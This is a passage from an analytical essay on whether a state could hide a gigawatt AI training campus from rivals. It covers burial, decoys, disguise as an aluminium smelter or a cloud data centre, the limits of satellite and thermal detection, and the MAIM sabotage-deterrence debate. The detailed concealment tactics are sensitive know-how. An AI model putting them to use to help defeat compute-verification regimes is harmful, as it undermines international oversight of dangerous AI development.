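Burying a campus in a single mountain would hide the layout of the halls, the number of cabinets and how fast workers installed them. Epoch AI could not count cooling units if they were underground or replaced by a pipe to the sea. The size of the excavation would be a poor guide to how much hardware was inside, because tight packing would let the reference project fit into a third of the space estimated from Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, and a builder could dig spare halls and leave them empty. The builder could then add chips for years without any visible construction, as long as it had enough power and cooling.

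The power and cooling connections would limit how far a rival could underestimate or overestimate the project. Engineers can estimate the maximum capacity of high-voltage lines from their design. If the rival could measure the cooling water's flow and temperature rise, it could calculate the heat released. A flow of 29 cubic metres a second warmed by 10°C, for example, would carry away about 1.2 gigawatts. But the flow through a submerged outlet is hard to measure from a satellite, and a builder could install larger pipes than it needed.

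Burial might also hide whether the computers were running. Moving fans and warm roofs can reveal this at a surface site, but a buried campus that released its heat into a large river or a strong sea current might show no clear change when it started up. Baker and colleagues think infrared images could help find hidden data centres, particularly alongside inspections, but they expect even inspectors to struggle to find well-hidden sites with strong security.

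The builder would find it harder to hide that it had dug something large and connected it to a gigawatt of power and a major water source. It would also still have to buy the same chips, and burial would add tunnelling crews to the thousands of people who already knew part of the secret.

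## Decoys and disguise

A buried campus needs as much power and cooling as one on the surface, so the builder may do better to let a rival see the equipment but mistake its purpose. Disguise makes the real site look like something else, such as a factory or an ordinary commercial data centre. Decoys are false sites that draw attention away from the real one and waste a rival's time, agents or missiles. Syria's disguised reactor at Al Kibar puzzled American analysts for years, but Israel bombed it before it started up. A gigawatt campus would have to stay disguised while running at full power.

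### The aluminium smelter

Dylan Patel made the strongest case for disguise in October 2024. He thought that if Xi Jinping became convinced that much larger computing projects would produce much better AI, Xi would pool China's chips. Patel also thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months in an area with plenty of power, such as the region around the Three Gorges Dam. He doubted that outsiders would notice it because so many factories were opening in China.

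China could also use an existing industrial site. Patel believed that the world's largest aluminium smelter was in China and used more than five gigawatts. He did not know whether anyone abroad could tell if it switched from making aluminium to running AI, since China could build ten other smelters to replace the lost metal. Jon Y, who runs the semiconductor channel Asianometry and took part in the same interview, objected that the more a country concentrates its computing, the more attention and sabotage it invites.

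The five-gigawatt figure is easy to check. A smelter makes aluminium by passing an electric current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten salt, and a modern one uses about 13.5 megawatt-hours per tonne. Five gigawatts would therefore produce:

5,000 MW × 8,766 hours ÷ 13.5 MWh per tonne ≈ 3.2 million tonnes a year

Mission Possible Partnership's *China Hongqiao Group* gives the capacity of the company's Hongtai smelter in Yunnan as 2.03 million tonnes a year, which implies a power demand of about 3.1 gigawatts. Patel's figure may be too high for a single plant, but his argument does not depend on it, because the reference project needs only 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts, as much as a smelter making 780,000 to 910,000 tonnes a year.

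A smelter of that size already has high-voltage lines and a large substation, and it draws power steadily day and night. A smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, used 450 to 480 megawatts until its owner idled it in 2022. TeraWulf, which bought the site, says in an energy plan for the state government that it will reuse the existing power lines to supply a 482-megawatt data centre, which Anthropic will rent (TeraWulf, 2026). According to Boling (2026), in *Century Aluminum Sale to TeraWulf Brings New Data Center Plans*, the site needed no rezoning because it was already zoned for heavy industry. County officials learned who the buyer was only shortly before the sale.

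The building work at Hawesville would be much easier to notice. Boling reports that TeraWulf will remove the old smelter equipment, including the chimney, and expects to begin operating in the second half of 2027, at least 17 months after buying the site. The company expects to need 800 to 1,000 construction workers. A secret builder would keep the chimney and work inside the existing sheds. A smelter's sheds can be nearly a kilometre long, so a few would have enough floor space for the reference project's cabinets. The builder would have to replace the rectifiers, which supply the smelter with direct current, but would not need to clear land. At Horinger, by contrast, Cottier and Bye saw in satellite images that data centres had replaced villages.

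### Heat, freight and workers

The first problem with disguising a data centre as a smelter is heat. Roughly half of the electricity a smelter uses becomes chemical energy in the metal, which leaves the site by truck or train. A data centre turns all its electricity into heat, so it would release about twice as much heat as a smelter drawing the same power.

A smelter also sheds its heat differently from a data centre. Its molten salt is at about 960°C. Ducts carry hot gas from the salt to a treatment plant and a chimney, and much of the remaining heat rises through vents along the roof. Skjervold's *New heat exchanger concept for aluminium smelter off-gas* puts the surplus heat at aluminium plants at 100–150°C and says that each of Norway's larger plants loses about a terawatt-hour a year through its gas, an average of 114 megawatts. Chips have to stay far cooler than molten salt. Their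 cooling water might leave the halls at 30 to 50°C, so large fans are needed to move enough air to carry its heat away. The reference project would need dozens of large cooling towers or hundreds of air-cooled chillers, and an aluminium smelter normally has nothing similar on its roof.

A smelter with its own coal power station, which many Chinese smelters have, would provide better cover. The station would already have cooling towers, so an analyst might not question a few more. But a gigawatt of computing would nearly double the heat that a one-gigawatt coal station's towers have to remove. A careful analyst who compared the towers with the size of the station would notice that it had more cooling than it needed.

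Freight would change too. Making a tonne of aluminium takes almost two tonnes of aluminium oxide and about 0.4 tonnes of carbon, so a smelter making 780,000 tonnes a year would send or receive about 7,100 tonnes of material a day, or almost 240 truckloads of 30 tonnes each. If the plant switched entirely to AI, that traffic would stop, and most of its workers would no longer travel there. The Hawesville smelter employed more than 600 people, while TeraWulf expects to need about 95, plus Anthropic's own staff. A builder could run empty trucks and fill the car park, but would have to do so every day for years.

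The builder could avoid most of these problems by converting only part of a very large smelter. The Hongtai smelter could give up 1.2 gigawatts and still make almost two-thirds of its aluminium. The chimney would keep smoking, and the fall in freight might look like an ordinary production cut. Yunnan's smelters have made several such cuts in recent years when dry weather left the province short of hydroelectric power. This version of Patel's idea is much more convincing than a complete conversion, although the builder would still have to explain the new cooling equipment.

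Replacing the lost metal would be slower than Patel implied. Argus Media's *China's Wanji to build aluminium capacity replacement* (2025) reports that Wanji, a Chinese producer, planned to start building a smelter in Xinjiang in March 2026 and begin production 21 months later, in December 2027. It would then demolish its old plant in Henan, which has a capacity of 580,000 tonnes and should use about 0.9 gigawatts. China limits its total aluminium capacity, so new smelters usually replace old ones. Hongqiao is also moving more than 60% of its production from Shandong to Yunnan. These moves leave behind large sites with strong grid connections, and demolition would explain cranes and trucks. But once a smelter had officially closed, it could no longer explain why the site was using a gigawatt.

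Disguise also does nothing about the chips, which would still have to come from a supply that rivals try to count.

### Smelters under observation

Metal traders already pay for satellite monitoring of smelters, because a shutdown can move prices. Earth-i's *Savant* describes a service that uses infrared and visible images to classify copper and nickel smelters as active or inactive. The service's copper index covers about 70% of the world's smelting capacity and 85% of China's, and its records for individual smelters go back to 2016. In spring 2026, Earth-i found that Iran's Sarchesmeh copper smelter had been offline since 28 March and that a second smelter appeared to have shut in early April, according to The Northern Miner's *China copper smelters hit record, space satellites show*. The European Space Agency describes a similar service for steel that checks daily on plants producing more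 than 95% of the world's known output.

The evidence for aluminium is thinner. Earth-i listed it among the industries the project was meant to cover, but the service it describes includes only copper and nickel. More broadly, *Global Satellite Monitoring of Exothermic Industrial Activity via Infrared Emissions* reports on the first daily worldwide programme for tracking gas flares and industrial sites that produce waste heat. But Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Research on Identification Methods of Industrial Heat Source Integrating Thermal Anomaly Features*, warn that the satellite products commonly used for this work have limited ability to detect sources below about 227°C. An aluminium smelter's exhaust gas is cooler than that, as are a data centre's exterior and outdoor equipment.

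Liu and colleagues developed a method for detecting cooler factories and tested it on Tangshan, an industrial city in northern China. They took 124 cloud-free Landsat images from 2020 to 2023, looked for spots more than 2°C warmer than their surroundings, and kept those that behaved like industrial sites over a whole year. When they checked the detections against sharper images, 86% were real industrial heat sources. In 2023 alone, the method flagged 1,065 sites across about 13,500 square kilometres, of which 886 were real. Warm factories can therefore be detected, but they are very common.

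This kind of monitoring would probably detect a smelter that went cold, but a converted smelter would stay warm and might remain on the list as an ordinary factory. To see the change, an analyst would need images sharp enough to show that the heat had moved from the roof vents and chimney to rows of cooling units. Commercial thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres could show this, but someone would first have to decide to look at that smelter.

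There are not many to look at. China's aluminium industry has a capacity of about 45 million tonnes a year. Even if all of it were in smelters just large enough to supply the reference project, there would be at most:

45,000,000 ÷ 780,000 ≈ 57 smelters

Patel is right that a gigawatt is too small to notice in China's national electricity figures. But a builder that used a smelter would have few to choose from, and an intelligence service could photograph all of them every month.

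Since 2024, the Hawesville conversion and other developments have made that list more obvious. Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) reports that the American company Alcoa has been trying to sell ten former smelter sites as data-centre developers look for power. A rival searching for hidden computing would now probably consider smelters early.

Nobody has published evidence that China has tried Patel's plan. Cottier and Bye's 2026 search of China's main data-centre hubs found no campus close to a gigawatt, but it provides very little evidence about smelters, which the researchers had no reason to examine.

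### The price of a decoy

A decoy is cheaper than a real campus mainly because it needs no chips. In Epoch AI's model, land, buildings and utility works account for $12 billion of the reference project's $38 billion cost. TeraWulf's equivalent figure for Hawesville is $9.5 million to $10 million per megawatt, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. A complete but empty copy of the reference project would therefore cost roughly $10 billion to $12 billion, about 30% as much as the real one.

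An empty decoy would look cold in thermal images once it was supposed to be running. SatVu (2025) released a picture of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in which the working chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out from the idle ones. The picture came from an earlier satellite whose camera had since failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. Its successor, HotSat-2, photographed a Cuban oil refinery two days before the government announced the first products from domestic crude, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026).

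To look warm, a decoy has to use real energy. Data-centre operators already test new cooling systems with banks of electric heaters, and a builder could leave these switched on. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of heating would cost:

1,000,000 kW × 8,766 hours × $0.05 ≈ $440 million a year

A state that could afford the campus could also afford a decoy that drew as much power, but it would have to find a second gigawatt of electricity and might have to build another power station. Burning gas in boilers and sending the hot water to the decoy's cooling towers would be cheaper. That might fool a rival that had only thermal images, but not one that could also measure the power flowing through the lines.

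The builder could save more money by heating the decoy only when a thermal satellite was due to pass over. The two Landsat satellites together pass over most places about every eight days, so an hour of heating per pass would cost only a few million dollars a year. But commercial operators can point their satellites at a site on request, and the builder would not know the schedules of some of a rival's secret satellites.

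A decoy needs no heat while it is supposedly under construction. A real campus of this size takes a year or more to build, and a decoy could plausibly take as long. Delays would not expose it, because real projects have them too. Epoch AI reports that construction of the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin paused in January 2025. Cottier and Bye report that one building at Horinger appeared complete in September 2026 but was not yet operating. In a country short of chips, a finished campus could produce no heat for months without seeming strange.

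A builder could therefore get some benefit from much cheaper decoys with plain sheds, dummy cooling units and a small substation. At an assumed $1,000 per square metre, 200,000 square metres of sheds would cost $200 million, about 0.5% of the cost of the reference project. Sheds for ten such sites would cost $2 billion.

The value of decoys would depend on how much money, time or risk it took a rival to check them. A satellite image costs a few thousand dollars at most, so a decoy shed that wasted only images would not be worth building. But recruiting an agent can take years, and a missile strike on another country can start a war. Decoys would therefore be most useful once a rival had no inexpensive, quick and low-risk way left to tell the sites apart.

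If a rival had to attack without being able to distinguish one real campus from ten decoys, its chance of hitting the right one would be:

chance of success = number of sites attacked ÷ total number of sites

Attacking one site would have a 9% chance of success, and attacking five would have a 45% chance. To be certain of success, the rival would have to attack all 11. It might decide not to attack, especially if some of the sites could be civilian.

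Decoys have a serious drawback for a state that wants to hide the whole programme. Eleven suspicious campuses would make a rival more confident that a secret project existed, even if it could not find the real one. Decoys therefore suit a state that fears bombing much better than one that fears setting off a race. Each decoy also adds construction workers who know the site is fake because its cooling units have no pipes, and any of them could tell a rival.

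### Decoys in wartime

Decoys have sometimes worked in war when the enemy had little time or only one kind of sensor. After German bombers devastated Coventry in November 1940, Britain built sites in open country that imitated burning cities. Crews lit oil, coal and wood by remote control once a raid had begun, so that later bombers would aim at the wrong fires. Britain eventually had more than 200 of these "Starfish" sites. One later estimate is that British decoys of all kinds drew about 5% of the bombs dropped on the country.

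The Starfish night decoys fooled aircrews who were looking by eye from moving aircraft. Dummy aircraft on false airfields had to pass inspection in daylight, and they drew far fewer attacks. The night decoys had to burn real fuel, as a convincing false campus would.

In 1999 Yugoslav forces used decoys against NATO's 78-day bombing campaign over Kosovo. They made fake guns from logs and old wheels, and fake tanks from wood and plastic sheeting. NATO aircrews mostly stayed above 4,500 metres to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and the decoys fooled them both by eye and through their targeting cameras, some of which recorded infrared.

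At the end of the campaign, American officials estimated that NATO had hit about 120 tanks. A NATO review that September confirmed 93, while *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that investigators on the ground had found the wrecks of only 14. Decoys explain only part of the gap between these counts, since Yugoslav troops also hid their real tanks and could have towed wrecks away. They were much less successful at protecting bridges, refineries and other large fixed targets, and an AI campus is far more like these than like a tank.

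Ukraine has used decoys in a similar way. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones had spotted the copies on camera and sent the coordinates to ships, which fired before anyone could take a closer look. Russia also sends cheap decoy drones alongside armed ones. Some carry reflectors that make them look larger on radar, so Ukrainian crews may waste ammunition on them.

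Painted decoys have been less successful. Russia painted the outlines of bombers on at least one of its airfields, but analysts recognised them as paintings in commercial satellite images. The analysts could enlarge the images and compare them with earlier ones, which a drone operator hunting a moving rocket launcher has no time to do.

A rival looking for an AI campus would be more like the satellite analysts. It could observe a site for years in visible light, infrared and radar, and compare the results with chip shipments and reports from agents. False campuses might delay its conclusions, but they are unlikely to mislead it for as long as the reference project would have to run. They also would not divert a missile once the rival had the real site's coordinates, because a campus cannot move.

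### An ordinary commercial campus

The cheapest disguise is to present the project as an ordinary large AI data centre run by a cloud company. A state could build the campus openly in the name of a new or existing company, which would give the cooling towers, generators, power lines and chip deliveries an innocent explanation. The builder would pay almost nothing extra and could work at full speed. The site's location and approximate size would be public, but its purpose could stay hidden. Even after analysing a site thoroughly, Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who uses it.

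The front company would need a believable business. If it had a gigawatt of computing but no customers, its competitors would notice before satellite analysts did. It could rent some halls to real customers and keep the rest for the state. That would leave less space for the secret project but provide genuine accounts, job advertisements and network traffic.

Disguising the project as a commercial data center works only where there are enough similar sites. The United States now has several campuses close to a gigawatt, including New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene. A rival that suspected one of them was the secret project would have to consider them all, so the real commercial sites would serve as decoys at no cost to the government.

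China has many data centres but few large ones. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024, in every region of the country. Strider and SCSP identify more than 750 exaflops of projected capacity (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese figures for AI computing usually do, the total equals about 760,000 H100s, which is less than the capacity of the reference project.

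A single gigawatt campus would attract attention in China even if it were presented as a company's data centre, because it would have about four and a half times the IT power of the Ulanqab campus, one of the largest that outsiders have identified. A builder could instead spread the project across six campuses the size of Horinger, each belonging to a different company and serving some ordinary customers. Training one model across all six would be harder, and more companies would have to keep the secret. But a satellite analyst who found every site would see what looked like six more commercial data centres in a country that is building hundreds.

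## How soon a rival would know, and what it would still not know

Splitting the project into six modest campuses, each in a different company's name, might hide it from an analyst who had only satellite pictures. But a rival service could compare those pictures with electricity records, chip sales and reports from people who had worked on the project. To keep it secret, the builder would have to control what all of these sources revealed for at least as long as construction took.

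### How weak signs combine

Signs that prove little on their own can be convincing together. In the hypothetical search described earlier, a program picked out one secret campus and 1,000 innocent buildings, so each building starts with odds of about 1 to 1,000 of being the campus. Every further sign multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of finding the sign at the real campus divided by the chance of finding it at an innocent building. The percentages below are illustrative guesses.

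| Sign | Real campus | Innocent building | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines that can carry a gigawatt | 90% | 2% | 45 |
| Far more cooling than the stated business needs | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| Workers who describe unusual secrecy | 50% | 5% | 10 |

A building with only the power lines would have about a 4% chance of being the campus. For a building with all three signs, the odds would be:

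(1 ÷ 1,000) × 45 × 20 × 10 = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 mean a probability of 90%.

A service can also use one source to decide where to try the next. Only about 20 of the 1,000 innocent buildings would have such power lines, so the service could limit its sharp thermal images to those and the campus. The images would rule out nearly all of the 20, and the service would then need informants at only one or two places. This saves a great deal of effort, because recruiting an agent can take years. But with these numbers, there is a 28% chance that the real campus would fail one of the first two tests and drop off the list.

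The arithmetic also assumes that the signs occur independently at innocent buildings, which is often false. A coal-fired power station, for example, has both heavy power lines and large cooling towers. If the cooling gave analysts no evidence beyond the power lines, the probability in the example would fall from 90% to 31%. A builder could exploit this by putting its campus beside a power station.

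### Time to discovery

A similar calculation gives a rough idea of how long the secret might last. Suppose a rival has four sources: satellite images, electricity data, estimates of chip supply, and people. Suppose also that each has a 30% chance per year of exposing the project. Nobody has measured such a rate, so 30% is only a convenient figure. If the sources are independent, then:

chance of discovery = 1 − 0.7^(4 × years)

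That comes to 76% in one year and 94% in two.

Suppressing a single source would help the builder little. Burying the campus, for example, would mainly weaken satellite images. Even eliminating one of the four sources entirely would lower the chance of discovery in the first year only from 76% to 66%. To have an even chance of staying hidden for two years, the builder would have to cut each source's chance of revealing the project to about 8% a year.

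Koopmanschap and Barten also expect combining methods to raise the chance of detection, provided the methods are independent. But a good cover story, such as presenting the campus as a cloud company's data centre, could defeat several methods at once. Analysts can also share a mistaken assumption, as American analysts did before India's 1998 nuclear tests.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the builder has found a disguise that works against all four sources and cuts each one's chance of success to 5% a year. Otherwise, each source has a 55% chance. The average for each source in the first year is still 30%, but the combined chance of discovery is much lower than if the sources were independent. The table compares this case with full independence and with the opposite extreme, where all four sources succeed or fail together.

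| Assumption | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent sources | 51% | 76% | 94% | 99% |
| Possible shared blind spot | 45% | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| Sources succeed or fail together | 16% | 30% | 51% | 72% |

If the rival's sources might share a blind spot, extra years of searching help it much less, because a disguise that has lasted two years is probably a good one. For the same reason, finding nothing is less reassuring. Suppose the rival starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the other country has a secret campus. After two years of searching without finding one, it should lower that to about 1% if its sources are independent, but only to about 8% if they might share a blind spot.

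The table's columns cover a range of plausible construction times. The American sites in Epoch AI's data took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of total facility power, and Patel thought China could do it in about six months. The Federation of American Scientists says that most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Google's Omaha campus was near the slow end of that range. According to Epoch AI, land clearing was under way in November 2021 and the first building was operating in April 2024. Under the assumptions in the first two rows, if a project took a year or longer to build, a rival would be more likely than not to discover it before it was finished.

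The true odds could be better or worse. The reference project is far larger than the nuclear sites that Iraq and Syria hid for six years or more, which favours the rival. But a rate of 30% may be too generous for chip estimates, because their margins of error are larger than the whole project. The sources also start producing evidence at different times. Suppliers and recruits may know about the project before anyone clears the land, while a thermal image shows little until the computers are running. A rival that relied mainly on heat would find the campus too late to stop it opening.

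### The smallest site a rival could expect to find

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that detection quickly becomes much harder below their threshold of about 10,000 H100e for sites that nobody is hiding, because more places look similar. They cite a 2023 estimate by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100e would need, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units, so its exterior would not reveal what it is.

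Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, because in their comparison of methods, satellites, aircraft and power records each work only partly against a concealed site of 100,000 H100e and fail against one of 10,000.

The reference project is far larger than any size they examine. A site that large is unlikely to be harder to find than one of 100,000, but the thresholds are too uncertain to settle this. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, Clymer's small test of an image classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten also call active concealment under-investigated.

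Their thresholds will change as chips improve, because each new generation provides more computing at a site with the same power and cooling. Better algorithms have a similar effect, because they reduce the computing needed for a dangerous capability.

A builder could also divide the project into twelve sites of 100,000 H100e, each with about 83 megawatts of IT power. Every one of them would then fall within the range where Koopmanschap and Barten cannot exclude a hidden site. If a rival had a 10% chance per year of finding any particular site, its chance of finding at least one in a year would be:

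1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%

On average, however, it would find only 1.2 of the twelve. The rival would most likely learn that a secret programme existed but think it was a tenth of its real size. A builder that feared bombing might accept that result, but one that wanted to hide the programme's existence would probably do better with a single well-disguised campus.

### What a located site would not reveal

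Even when nobody is hiding a site, outsiders may not know who uses its computers. Google's ownership of the Omaha campus is public, but Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as its user with the label "speculative". If a state built a campus in a company's name, the same uncertainty could hide the project's purpose.

The types of chips are uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that the Omaha campus uses four types of Google's own AI chips, based partly on which chips were available and how efficient they are. It expects the campus's IT power to grow by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while its computing capacity grows about 4.5-fold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100 equivalents. A rival that could measure only the cooling equipment would miss most of the growth in computing capacity.

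Public statements often fill this gap. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's reasoning about an xAI site, where satellite images showed gas turbines that looked connected and had little construction around them. From this and Elon Musk's earlier social media posts, Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were operational. The images supported Musk's figure, but Epoch AI could not have worked it out from the images alone, and the head of a secret project would not post such a figure.

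According to the Federation of American Scientists, Heim and Pilz argued more broadly in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from them. The Federation replies that images are still valuable as an independent check on construction and visible equipment, and for broad estimates of capacity.

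The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Epoch AI's work on cooling equipment shows that outsiders can often estimate how much power a site could use, which answers part of Heim and Pilz's objection. Its actual use is harder to judge, partly because analysts can count a cooling tower's fans but cannot determine their speed, as the Federation notes. The Federation also largely concedes the point about chips, recommending images for checking construction milestones and visible infrastructure rather than for measuring computing or activity inside the buildings.

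A rival that somehow knew the exact number and type of chips could calculate the most computing the campus could do. If the reference project used its chips at 40% of their peak performance for 100 days, it would perform:

1,200,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ per second × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁷ operations

The builder could use the same chips to train one enormous model, train a hundred smaller ones or run finished models for millions of users, and could switch between these jobs without changing anything outside.

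The amount of computing also does not determine how capable the resulting AI is. AI Frontiers' essay on observability lists three other drivers of progress: new algorithms, new model architectures and ways to learn more from the same data. A method that needed a third as much computing for the same result would help the builder as much as two more campuses. Neither satellites nor chip suppliers would detect the gain. DeepSeek's developers attributed the success of R1, the model that surprised American officials, partly to better algorithms.

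### Deterrence by sabotage

These limits are a serious problem for the best-known plan to stop states from racing to build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin by covertly interfering with training and go on to physical attacks on data centres. The plan is meant to deter states from making such a bid because they expect this response.

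To make such a threat, a rival needs to know where the project is and when it has become dangerous enough to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that a rival could locate the project, and expect satellites to observe a purpose-built state compound easily. The physical evidence mostly supports them for a single gigawatt campus on the surface. Wildeford and Delaney are less confident, because a state might build underground or spread its computing over many places. They add that a rival might misjudge an AI's offensive capabilities even if it was developed in the open.

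Knowing when to attack is harder. The main example in *Superintelligence Strategy* of a line that a state should not cross is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and build their own successors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that foreign governments could not monitor such a line. A state could approach it in many small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. It could also move quickly from acceptable work, such as having AI write ordinary software, to a decisive military advantage. Developers have been unable to predict how good their own next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can add abilities after the main training is over. A rival would have to judge all this from a distance, through spies and intercepted messages.

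In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a competitor's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND earlier warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

In the AI Frontiers essay, Jason Ross Arnold explains how this could happen. A government that waits for better evidence may lose everything if the rival succeeds first, so it may prefer to attack on weak evidence. The rival understands this and has a reason to strike first. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could happen faster than spies can report it, and that work spread across many laboratories is difficult to watch. A state might publish false information to appear further behind than it is. Spying itself can also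 raise tensions, because an agent checking on a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its technology.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would endanger any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopted MAIM. They cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond, though MIRI notes that others think it could happen too quickly for that. They also don't think deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. If a state hardens its data centres and refuses all requests for openness, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat the refusal as evidence of its intentions.

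That last argument applies only if the rival knows there is something to ask about, so it would not help a government that had never noticed the reference project or believed it was a cloud company's data centre. By the same reasoning, however, late discovery would be more dangerous for the builder, because a rival that uncovered a hidden gigawatt campus would have good reason to assume hostile intent, even if it knew nothing about the models inside.

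Hendrycks and Khoja's main remedy is transparency. They think the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not depend on espionage alone. They mention checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They expect governments to accept such intrusive measures only under strong pressure, which deterrence would provide.

MIRI calls this reasoning circular, because a state would need transparency to know when to carry out its threat but could get transparency only by making a threat that already worked. The objection is strongest when the rival knows nothing about the project, since a rival that has found a suspicious site can ask to see it, as the United States did with the North Korean tunnels at Kumchang-ri. The builder would still have an incentive to show inspectors one campus while hiding another.

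MIRI would instead base the limit on something that outsiders can observe more easily, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in data centres. A rival would then need to know only that a large site existed, not what its computers were doing. Such a limit would have serious drawbacks, because it would also stop commercial projects and delay the other benefits of advanced AI. It would also encourage builders to split their computing among sites just below the limit. If the limit were 100,000 H100e, for example, a rival would have to look for sites of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out.

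Mazarr would replace the threat of attack with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also invest heavily in learning about AI progress abroad. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would give one country complete dominance. The plan also includes hiding and dispersing parts of a country's AI infrastructure to protect it from a first strike, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable to each other. If both countries followed Mazarr's advice on concealment, each would find it much harder to learn how far the other had got.
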